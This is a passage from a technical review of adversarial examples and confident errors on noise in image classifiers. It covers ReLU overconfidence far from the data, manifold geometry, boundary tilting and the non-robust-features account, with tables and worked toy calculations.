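Training on plain noise has the same limitation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on clean digits. The network remained vulnerable to noise altered by one fast gradient sign step. They gave no success rate for this attack, so it is unclear whether the training helped at all against optimized noise. The result matches their finding that training with random noise barely protects real digits against small perturbations. Random noise mostly cancels out in a dot product, so a network can learn to handle it while remaining sensitive to a step aligned with its gradient.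 Training on random noise falls short against both failures, plausibly for the same reason, and this is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the high error rates on oversized noise.

### ReLU networks along a ray

The appendix argued from linear models to deep networks by analogy. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, replaced the analogy with a theorem. It covers networks that combine ReLU units with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and with max or average pooling. Every such network is *piecewise affine*. It divides the input space into finitely many convex, flat-sided regions, and within region $l$ its logits are $V^lx+a^l$ for a fixed matrix $V^l$ and vector $a^l$. If no $V^l$ has two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

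$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p_k(\alpha x)=1.$$

The proof follows the ray $\alpha x$ outwards from the origin. A straight line can't leave a convex region and re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some point on the ray stays in one of them. There, the logit of class $j$ is $\alpha\,v_j\cdot x+a_j$, where $v_j$ is row $j$ of that region's matrix. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_j\cdot x$. Ties occur only for a set of inputs with zero volume. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the winning logit gives

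$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{\alpha(v_j-v_k)\cdot x+a_j-a_k}}.$$

Every $(v_j-v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows. The linear example shows the same effect. With equal-sized weights of 0.02 and no bias, a standard Gaussian noise image typically scores about 0.56 in absolute value, which gives 64% confidence. Multiplying the image by 10 raises the score to 5.6 and the confidence to 99.6%.

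A normally trained network would hardly ever violate the condition on the rows. Dividing all logits by a fixed constant is a common way to make a network less confident, but it only delays the approach to 1.

The theorem relies on exact linearity very far from the data, whereas the account of small perturbations relies on approximate linearity very close to it. A network can have one without the other. Near the data, a network with sigmoid hidden layers may be approximately linear because its units work in their nearly straight middle range, but its logits are bounded along every ray because sigmoids flatten out for large inputs. A ReLU network could bend sharply around each training image and still be linear further out. Evidence for one kind of linearity is therefore only weak evidence for the other.

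Methods that fix overconfidence far from the training data are concrete examples of this separation. *Bayesian* networks use a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed setting. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent confidence from approaching 1 far from the data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains that the score grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but so does the uncertainty it is divided by, so their ratio approaches a constant. Confidence therefore stays below 1 but can still be well above an even split. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) adds a second network that separates training data from other inputs, and proves that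 the combined classifier becomes less confident as inputs move away from the training data.

The last-layer repair works as a small intervention test. In a two-class model with the Gaussian centred on the trained weights, the score is linear in those weights, so its distribution is symmetric around the original score and the more probable class stays the same. The repair changes only the confidences, so it limits confidence at infinity but leaves every small-perturbation adversarial example in place.

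### Networks that are unsure far away

RBF networks have the opposite behaviour built in. Hein and colleagues proved this for networks whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the $N$ training examples $x_i$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{ki}\exp\left(-\gamma\,\|x-x_i\|^2\right).$$

Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_i|c_{ji}-c_{ki}|$ over all pairs of classes. With $K$ classes, every class probability lies within $\delta$ of $1/K$ whenever

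$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\delta)}.$$

This holds because, at distance $r$ or more, each bump is at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no two logits differ by more than $Ae^{-\gamma r^2}$, and nearly equal logits give nearly equal probabilities. For example, with ten classes, $A=100$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the condition becomes $r\ge11.8$. A uniform noise image of 784 pixels lies about 16.2 from every purely black-and-white picture, so this network would assign each digit a probability between 9% and 11%.

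This agrees with the RBF network's 0% error rate in Goodfellow and colleagues' noise test. Replacing linear units with RBF units eliminated the confident errors on plain noise, although the network still mislabeled over half the perturbed digits. The comparison isn't quite even, because the noise samples were unoptimized while the digits had been altered by a gradient step. A search starting from noise could still move towards a stored training example until that example's bump takes effect.

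The resistance also has drawbacks. A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, which helps it generalize but also makes it respond to unfamiliar inputs. An RBF unit responds only near one point, so it generalizes poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with quadratic units, nearly every model inhibited enough to resist perturbations had a high error rate on its training set.

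### Back inside the pixel range

The ReLU theorem needs unbounded inputs. Pixel values have a fixed range, and most rays leave that range long before the limit matters, so the theorem doesn't directly explain any fooling image that a screen can display. Hein and colleagues pointed this out and measured what happens within the range.

They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing values uniformly, then smoothed them and rescaled them to fit between 0 and 1. For the optimized version, they took 200 gradient steps towards higher confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. In a separate experiment, they multiplied uniform noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, then clipped the values back to the pixel range. The table gives the results for ordinarily trained networks. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar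 to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Training data | Mean confidence, real test images | Mean confidence, plain noise | Mean confidence, optimized noise | Median scaling factor | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

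Plain noise gets lower confidence than real images on every dataset. On MNIST, a randomly chosen real digit gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 99.8% of the time, but only 3.1% of the time once the noise has been optimized. The optimized images stay within the pixel range, and they are fooling images in the strict sense because they have no structure resembling digits or objects. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses a similar procedure, starting from uniform noise and projecting the image back into the pixel range after every gradient step.

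Confidence on plain noise was 46.3% here, whereas Goodfellow's MNIST maxout network averaged 92.8% confidence on its errors and made errors on nearly every sample. Oversized inputs probably explain some of the gap, but the networks also differ, and smoothing changes the noise. Training for low confidence on plain noise failed against optimized noise on three of Hein and colleagues' four datasets, which confirms the result from Goodfellow's noise-trained network.

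The clipped images are harder to interpret. Confidence stayed high even though clipping moves an image off the ray, where the theorem no longer applies. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets 88% of the values to full brightness, and a factor of 28.1 sets 96%. Most of these images outside MNIST are therefore nearly white with scattered specks, and thousands of them may be variations on one image that the network happens to label confidently.

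Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that confidence often falls as inputs become less like the training data. They tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, rotation and sketches in place of photographs. Predictions tended to move towards the best constant prediction, meaning the best one possible while ignoring the input. For a classifier, this assigns each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so confidence is usually low.

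Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Training images produce internal signals that line up with the few directions the weights respond to strongly. Signals from unfamiliar images line up less well and shrink from layer to layer, until the network's constant bias terms dominate the output. This is compatible with Hein's theorem because their theoretical analysis limits inputs to a length of at most 1, whereas the theorem lets the length grow without limit. They also name adversarial inputs as an exception to the pattern.

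Their mechanism suggests that optimization matters so much because random noise rarely lines up with the directions the network responds to, while a gradient search finds those directions. This is the cancelling-and-aligning argument applied to a deep network. It supports a shared explanation for small perturbations and optimized noise, but gives no reason to expect high confidence on unoptimized noise inside the pixel range.

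### How the search shapes the picture

Gradient steps from noise produce static and CPPN evolution produces patterns, but this difference need not come from different defects in the network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the geometric structure in the CPPN images comes from the search procedure and isn't needed to fool the network. The experiments of Nguyen and colleagues support this, since static, CPPN patterns and gradient-made images all fooled the same network. The network does have some influence on the patterns. Across 50 independent CPPN runs on MNIST, images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. But the static that the same network labelled 1 or 2 with 99.99% confidence looked nothing like handwritten digits, so the bars were only one of many ways to produce the label.

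A network's apparent resistance to fooling also depends partly on the starting image. Gupta and colleagues ran their single-pixel search from black, white and random-pixel images. Black worked best, white took somewhat longer to reach high confidence, and random pixels worked worst. When the search started from random pixels, ResNet-50 was the hardest network to fool and ViT-B/16 the easiest.

Researchers can steer a search until its images become recognizable and so stop being fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues made their gradient images more recognizable by adding penalties to the search. With a mild penalty on large pixel values, average confidence was still 98.6%. With more blurring, some images became even clearer, but for many classes confidence never reached 99%.

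In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimized an image to match a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", using CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. Changing the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Averaging gradients over three CLIP models, and over randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image, added some structure. The decisive change was to build the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224 and optimize them together. A gradient step could then change broad areas of colour as easily as single pixels, and the search produced recognizable scenes, although nobody had trained the models to generate images.

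CLIP similarity isn't softmax confidence, so the noise-like patterns fall outside the definition of a fooling image used here. The comparison also rests on example pictures and doesn't establish whether the recognizable scenes match the caption as closely as the noise does. Fort and Whitaker report that quality varied between runs, that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and that they have no full theory of why the layered search avoids noise. But the experiment shows that one network can score both noise and a sensible picture as good matches, and that which one turns up depends largely on the search.

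The appearance of a fooling image is therefore a poor guide to its cause. Optimized noise and small perturbations both look like static because both are made by following pixel gradients without a smoothness constraint or penalty, so the resemblance isn't strong evidence for a shared cause.

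## Inputs on and off the data manifold

Following the gradient can turn a photograph into an image that the classifier mislabels, or noise into one that it labels confidently, but this doesn't explain why a trained classifier responds so strongly to patterns that its training images never contain. One explanation starts from the fact that very few possible images look like anything. Two numbers are enough to describe the differences between photographs of a cup that vary only in camera height and lamp brightness, so these photographs form a two-dimensional surface inside the 150,528-dimensional space of colour images. Researchers often assume that natural images lie near a similar surface, called the *data manifold*, which has more than two dimensions but far fewer than the number of pixel values. Inputs on the surface are *on-manifold* and all others are *off-manifold*.

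Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, made this precise. They give each class its own manifold of dimension $k$ in a space of dimension $d$. The difference $d-k$ is the *codimension*, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. All points within $\varepsilon$ of the manifold form a tube around it, and an adversarial example is any point in a class's tube that the classifier assigns to another class. A fooling image lies outside every such tube, because no human would assign it to a class. (The region a network assigns to a class is a different set from the class's manifold and can have many more dimensions.)

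Nobody can write down the manifold for real images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, used principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions along which a dataset varies most. On MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% of the variance and 153 account for 95%. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 98 and 216 out of 3,072. The variance tails off gradually, so the number of dimensions depends on the chosen cutoff. A surface also has zero volume, so a little camera noise is enough to move a photograph off it. In practice, researchers have to give the manifold some thickness and choose how much.

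### Directions that training ignores

The argument for a shared cause is that training corrects a network only where there is training data. The loss doesn't constrain the network's response along directions in which the training images don't vary, so that response is arbitrary. A small change in such a direction may flip a real image's label, and a large one may produce a meaningless image that the network labels confidently.

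A linear classifier with two classes and 1,001 inputs shows how this could work. Suppose the data vary along the first coordinate and are zero in the other 1,000. The score is

$$s(x)=w_0x_0+\sum_{i=1}^{1000}w_ix_i.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is proportional to $x_i$, which is zero for every unused coordinate. Gradient descent therefore fits $w_0$ and leaves the other weights at their random initial values, say 0.05 or −0.05. A training example with a score of 3 is classified correctly with 95% confidence. Changing each unused coordinate by 0.1, in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by $1000\times0.1\times0.05=5$ to −2, and the predicted label flips.

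Changing each unused coordinate by 1 shifts the score by 50 if all the changes move the score in the same direction. An input with $x_0=0$ and 1 or −1 everywhere else resembles neither class, but the classifier is almost certain of its label if the signs are chosen this way. With random signs, changing each coordinate by 0.1 typically shifts the score by only 0.16, and changing each by 1 shifts it by only 1.6.

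Weight decay removes both failures in these directions. It multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each training step. The loss gradient restores $w_0$ but not the unused weights, which shrink to 0.7% of their initial size after 5,000 steps with a factor of 0.999. The two shifts fall to 0.03 and 0.34, so the real example keeps its label and the meaningless input gets 58% confidence. Leftover weights thus pass the simple-model test and, in this model, the intervention test.

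Weight decay doesn't remove every confident error. Even if all the unused weights are zero, a point ten times as far along the first coordinate as the example above scores 30. Training did fit that direction, so this is the kind of extrapolation that Hein and colleagues' theorem describes.

Transfer between networks is a more serious difficulty. A second classifier trained on the same data from new random weights has unrelated leftover weights, so a perturbation that shifts the first classifier's score by 5 typically shifts the second's by 0.16. Real perturbations and fooling images transfer far more often than such a small shift would allow, so leftover weights can't be the whole cause.

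Melamed and colleagues proved a version of the toy case for two-layer ReLU networks. Their data lie on a flat subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused, and gradient descent trains only the first layer. If a share $q$ of the hidden units is active at a point on the subspace, then with high probability the part of the gradient that points off the subspace has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,\ell}{2d}}.$$

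With half the units active and 90% of the dimensions unused, the gradient has length 0.47. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of about 6 would cancel a score of 3. For comparison, an input of 784 values of size 1 has length 28.

The gradient may change as the input moves, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that provably flips the label. It points along the same line for every input, and only its sign and length vary. But the proof requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$ for a network with $m$ hidden units, which allows at most three hidden units at MNIST's 784 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof.

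They also ran experiments beyond the scope of the theorem. They projected MNIST onto a 32-dimensional subspace, trained three-layer networks from initial first-layer weights of different sizes, and attacked 200 points. Smaller initial weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted perturbations and with perturbations off the subspace, but had almost no effect on robustness to perturbations within it. This is good evidence that leftover initial weights cause some small-perturbation errors. The experiment didn't test confidence on distant inputs, and the projection put the data on an exactly flat subspace, as the theory requires. Whether the result holds for curved manifolds is an open problem.

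### Tilted boundaries

Real images usually vary a little even in their least important directions, so training does affect the weights along them. Tanay and Griffin argue that training can make these weights too large. In their *boundary tilting* account, rotating a boundary that separates two classes well towards a direction in which the data hardly vary causes few training images to change sides, but brings the boundary much closer to all of them.

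Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the direction that separates the classes and 0.001 along another. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. But for an image one unit from the boundary along the separating direction, the shortest distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. After the tilt, the classifier's score rises $\tan 81^\circ=6.3$ times as fast along the low-variance direction as along the separating one. A short step in the low-variance direction changes the classification of a real image, and a long step produces a high score for an input unlike any in the data. Tilting the boundary of a linear model therefore also produces both small-perturbation adversarial examples and fooling images.

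Overfitting may cause a classifier to tilt. Tanay and Griffin returned to their artificial images, whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other, and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new data. A regularized support vector machine, which allows some training errors to keep its weights small, stayed within 3 degrees of the direction joining the two class averages. An unregularized one fitted every noise image and deviated by 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations similar to those that fool deep networks then fooled it.

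On MNIST's 3s and 7s, weakening the regularization in steps raised the deviation from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularization than that, the classifier fitted the training digits almost perfectly, did worse on new ones and relied more on low-variance directions.

The weights never tilted along directions in which the digits didn't vary at all, because those directions can't help fit the data. So tilting and leftover weights are different mechanisms, even though both involve directions in which the data vary little or not at all. Tilting fits the evidence on transfer better because it depends on the training images, so two classifiers trained on the same images could share a tilt.

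Weight decay failed when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training so that every direction had equal variance. The best regularized classifier had a test error of 1.5% but deviated by 90 degrees in pixel space, and perturbations of length about $10^{-18}$ changed its labels. Weight decay penalizes large weights on the rescaled inputs, but a small weight there can correspond to an enormous one on the original pixels. Deep networks also apply most of their weights to internal features instead of pixels, so weight decay may not work for them as it did in the toy case. Tanay and Griffin hypothesized, but didn't test, that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting.

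### High codimension

Even a network that is correct everywhere on the manifold may make many errors in the tube around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the volume of this tube with that of the small balls around training points, the only regions that adversarial training checks. For example, the training points could lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet in $d$-dimensional space, in a grid just dense enough for balls of radius 1 around them to cover the sheet. By their formula, these balls fill at most a fraction $\pi/d$ of the sheet's tube of radius 1, or 0.6% in 500 dimensions. A network could therefore be correct in every ball, and so on the whole sheet, while mislabelling more than 99% of the tube.

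One test of the idea used two parallel sheets, with 450 training points in total. Adversarial training left errors well within the radius used in training, and these errors became easier to find as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped but didn't remove them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors under the same attack with 450 points. High codimension therefore makes errors possible but not inevitable. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), uses this geometry to modify adversarial training and reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

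Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of the perturbations. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles and counted how many one-step perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives the share expected if directions were random.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10 degrees | Random directions within 10 degrees |
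|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At high codimension, where the off-manifold account is supposed to matter most, the perturbations are no more perpendicular to the circle than random ones, because nearly every direction leads off the circle. At codimension 1, the only perpendicular direction also leads straight to the other circle, so any sensible classifier would yield mostly perpendicular perturbations. The measurements are therefore consistent with off-manifold errors but give little evidence that the network is especially weak off the manifold.

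### Errors that stay on the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele separated the two kinds of error directly. They built a dataset called FONTS by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. The dataset's manifold is known exactly because a program can generate every valid image from the letter, the typeface and the transformation settings.

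Stutz and colleagues first attacked networks in the usual way, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and then searched for the closest valid image to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original test image, so the perturbations had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours. But a random change to 784 pixels would also have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace, so perturbations can be nearly perpendicular to the manifold without any special bias towards off-manifold directions.

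They then confined the attack to the manifold. On FONTS, they changed the transformation settings instead of the pixels. For datasets without a known manifold, they trained an image generator for each class, which turns a short code into an image, and altered the code slightly. These attacks also caused errors, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Errors were much harder to find on the manifold and usually involved larger changes to the image, so some might exceed a strict limit on pixel changes. The generators also sometimes produced images that weren't quite valid characters.

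In their most informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 250 to 40,000 images. As test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, which more data can reduce. Ordinary small-perturbation examples must have some other cause. They lie mostly off the manifold, which is compatible with leftover weights or tilting.

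The strongest counterexample to a purely off-manifold cause uses artificial data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere, and so on the data manifold, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

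Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors must be close whenever they aren't extremely rare. If a classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a fraction $\mu$ of a normal distribution. For $\mu=1\%$ and $n=500$, the distance is $2.33/22.4=0.10$. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws it. Even if the errors are packed into a cap around one pole, a cap containing 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. At one error in 10 million, the bound is still only 0.23.

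### Replies to the sphere experiment

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were badly undersampled and have codimension 1, whereas image data are thought to have high codimension. Both points are correct and limit what the experiment implies about images, but it still shows that small-perturbation errors can occur even when inputs stay on the manifold.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) replies that a better method solves the problem with a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking all points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 joins the inner points and isolates the outer ones, which gives a classifier with almost no errors on natural or perturbed points. Nearest neighbours, which worked well on the flat sheets, fail here because an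 inner and an outer point are typically 1.64 apart, closer than two outer points, so an outer point's nearest neighbour is usually an inner one. The theorem still holds because it only limits how far away a classifier's errors can be if it makes any.

Gilmer and colleagues found that the theorem doesn't explain errors on MNIST. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% test error had its nearest errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the shape of the data allows a similar error rate with errors about five times as far away. Another constructed set, placed along a low-variance direction, contains only 0.01% of digits but lies at an average distance of 0.084 from them. A classifier can therefore be wrong about almost no real digits and still have errors extremely close to most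 of them, as the tilting account requires.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later proofs about when small-perturbation errors are unavoidable. One result shows that even perfect classifiers have them if images are spread over the whole pixel cube and no class has too high a density anywhere. Another shows that they are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of the space. Data on a thin manifold violate the first result's density condition, so if the manifold assumption is roughly right, that proof doesn't show that errors on photographs are inevitable. The paper adds that the earlier studies don't directly settle the role of input dimension.

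### Near the data and far from it

In the sphere problem, the ReLU network also confidently assigned some points far from the data to the inner sphere. These points were more than 2 units from the centre, in one two-dimensional slice of the input space chosen to contain an on-manifold error. They belong to neither class, so they are the counterpart of fooling images.

A simpler network from the same experiments shows why the two can occur together. After a suitable rotation of the input, its score is a positive multiple of

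$$\sum_i\alpha_iz_i^2-1,$$

and a positive score means "outer sphere". It classifies both spheres perfectly if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. On a typical point, the mistakes average out. If one coefficient is 0.2, the boundary along that axis lies 2.24 from the centre. The network then mislabels the outer sphere there and also assigns a point at distance 2 to the inner sphere.

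The network still makes confident errors far from the data after its coefficients are corrected. With every $\alpha_i$ at 0.76, the boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15, midway between the classes, so no classifier could withstand larger perturbations to points in both classes. But the expression above is 0.28 on the outer sphere and 75 at a distance of 10 from the centre. If the network classifies real outer points with any confidence, it assigns the distant point to the outer class with near certainty.

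Nearly every possible picture is off the manifold, so finding both failures there is only weak evidence that they share a cause. Stronger evidence would come from how the score changes with distance from the manifold. In the linear toy case, the slope is the same at every distance, so reducing it helps with both failures. But a pair of ReLU units per unused coordinate can make the score respond only to the amount by which that coordinate's size exceeds 0.2. Changing each coordinate by 0.1 then has no effect, while changing each by 1 still shifts the score by $1000\times0.05\times0.8=40$. This removes the small-perturbation error but leaves the confident fooling input, and training on perturbations of up to 0.1 would not correct it because they don't change the score.

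Distances in real tasks are large enough for such a change in slope. In Gilmer and colleagues' convolutional network, the nearest error to an MNIST digit was 1.3 away on average, while uniform noise is about 16 from any purely black-and-white picture. Leftover weights or a tilted boundary could cause both failures if their effect persisted over that whole distance, but none of these image experiments measured the effect both near the data and far from it in the same network.

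## Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that many small-perturbation errors come from patterns in the data that predict the correct label, rather than from faults in what a network learned, such as leftover weights or tilted boundaries. People can't see these patterns, but networks learn them along with visible ones because ordinary training only requires correct labels. If fooling images contain the same patterns, both kinds of error have a common source in the data.

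### Useful and robustly useful features

Take two classes with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A *feature* is any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $D$. It is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

Let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of perturbations allowed at $x$. A useful feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still predicts the label under the worst of them:

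$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition, but an attacker can push the second average below zero.

Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white images have a robust feature. Let $f$ be twice the mean brightness of the right half, minus 1. It equals 1 for one class and −1 for the other, so its usefulness is 1. A change of up to 0.25 per pixel lowers its usefulness to 0.5 at worst.

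As an example of a non-robust feature, suppose an input has 1,000 values, each equal to $0.1y$ plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one value has the same sign as the label $y$ 54% of the time, but their sum does so 99.9% of the time. Scaled to unit variance, the sum has a usefulness of 0.95. Subtracting $0.2y$ from every value, a change a fifth as large as the noise, reduces the usefulness to −0.95. The most accurate classifier for these data relies entirely on the sum, so its vulnerability isn't due to a mistake in training.

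Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates are independent, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gets a weight of 1, while one with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05 gets a weight of 40. The boundary therefore tilts by about 89 degrees towards the low-variance coordinate, and moving an input at the centre of its class by 0.15 along that coordinate, towards the other class, changes its predicted class. This tilt makes the classifier as accurate as possible, whereas Tanay and Griffin blamed such tilts on overfitting.

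### Removing non-robust features from a dataset

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out non-robust features, since features can't be deleted from a photograph directly. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced activations similar to those of $x$ in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the result the label of $x$. Because the starting image had no connection to that label, only the patterns that the robust network uses should predict it.

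They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. They also built versions of both datasets from Gaussian noise, using 10,000 steps.

| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
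| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust filter, from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust filter, from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, standard filter, from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, standard filter, from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the data affect vulnerability. The result also held for networks whose architecture differed from the filter's, so the images don't simply encode the filter's weights.

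The gain is smaller at larger perturbation budgets and under stronger attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the robust dataset and used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, to test models trained on it. Robust accuracy against L2 perturbations was 19.49% with the usual random flips and crops of the training images, and 8.24% without them. Removing non-robust features in this way reduces vulnerability to adversarial examples but leaves most of it in place.

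### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether small perturbations contain enough information to teach a network the classes. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class $t$, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to $t$, and labeled the result $t$. To a person, the result is a normal photograph with the wrong label. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

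They picked the target class either at random or by a fixed rule that gave each class the label of the next one on the list, so all cats became "deer". Besides CIFAR-10, they used ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs and insects. They limited the L2 norm of the perturbations to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet groups test accuracy |
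|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, a network that learned only the visible content would label a clean image of a cat "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong. The actual network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also hold for unperturbed photographs.

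The toy models show why leftover weights can't produce this result. In the earlier example, real data vary only along the first coordinate, and the attack changes 1,000 unused ones. A new classifier trained on the perturbed, relabelled examples learns to use these 1,000 coordinates, but they are zero in clean data. Any weight it puts on the first coordinate has the wrong sign, so it can't classify clean data correctly. By contrast, in the example with 1,000 weakly predictive values, subtracting $0.2y$ changes their mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, the mean of the opposite class. The relabelled inputs are then statistically the same as real members of their new class, so a classifier trained on them learns the right rule.

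In the random-label version, some of the accuracy can come from robust features. Random relabelling makes visible features uncorrelated with the new labels, but the perturbation can then add a faint trace of the target's visible features, such as a slightly bluer background for "airplane". In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to such leaked robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed rule avoids this problem, because the visible features still correlate strongly with the original class and a small perturbation can't reverse that. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figures.

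This account also explains transfer. Networks trained on the same kind of data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features in one network also affects others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. Five architectures are a small sample, but the pattern is specific to this explanation.

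### Perturbations that don't teach the target class

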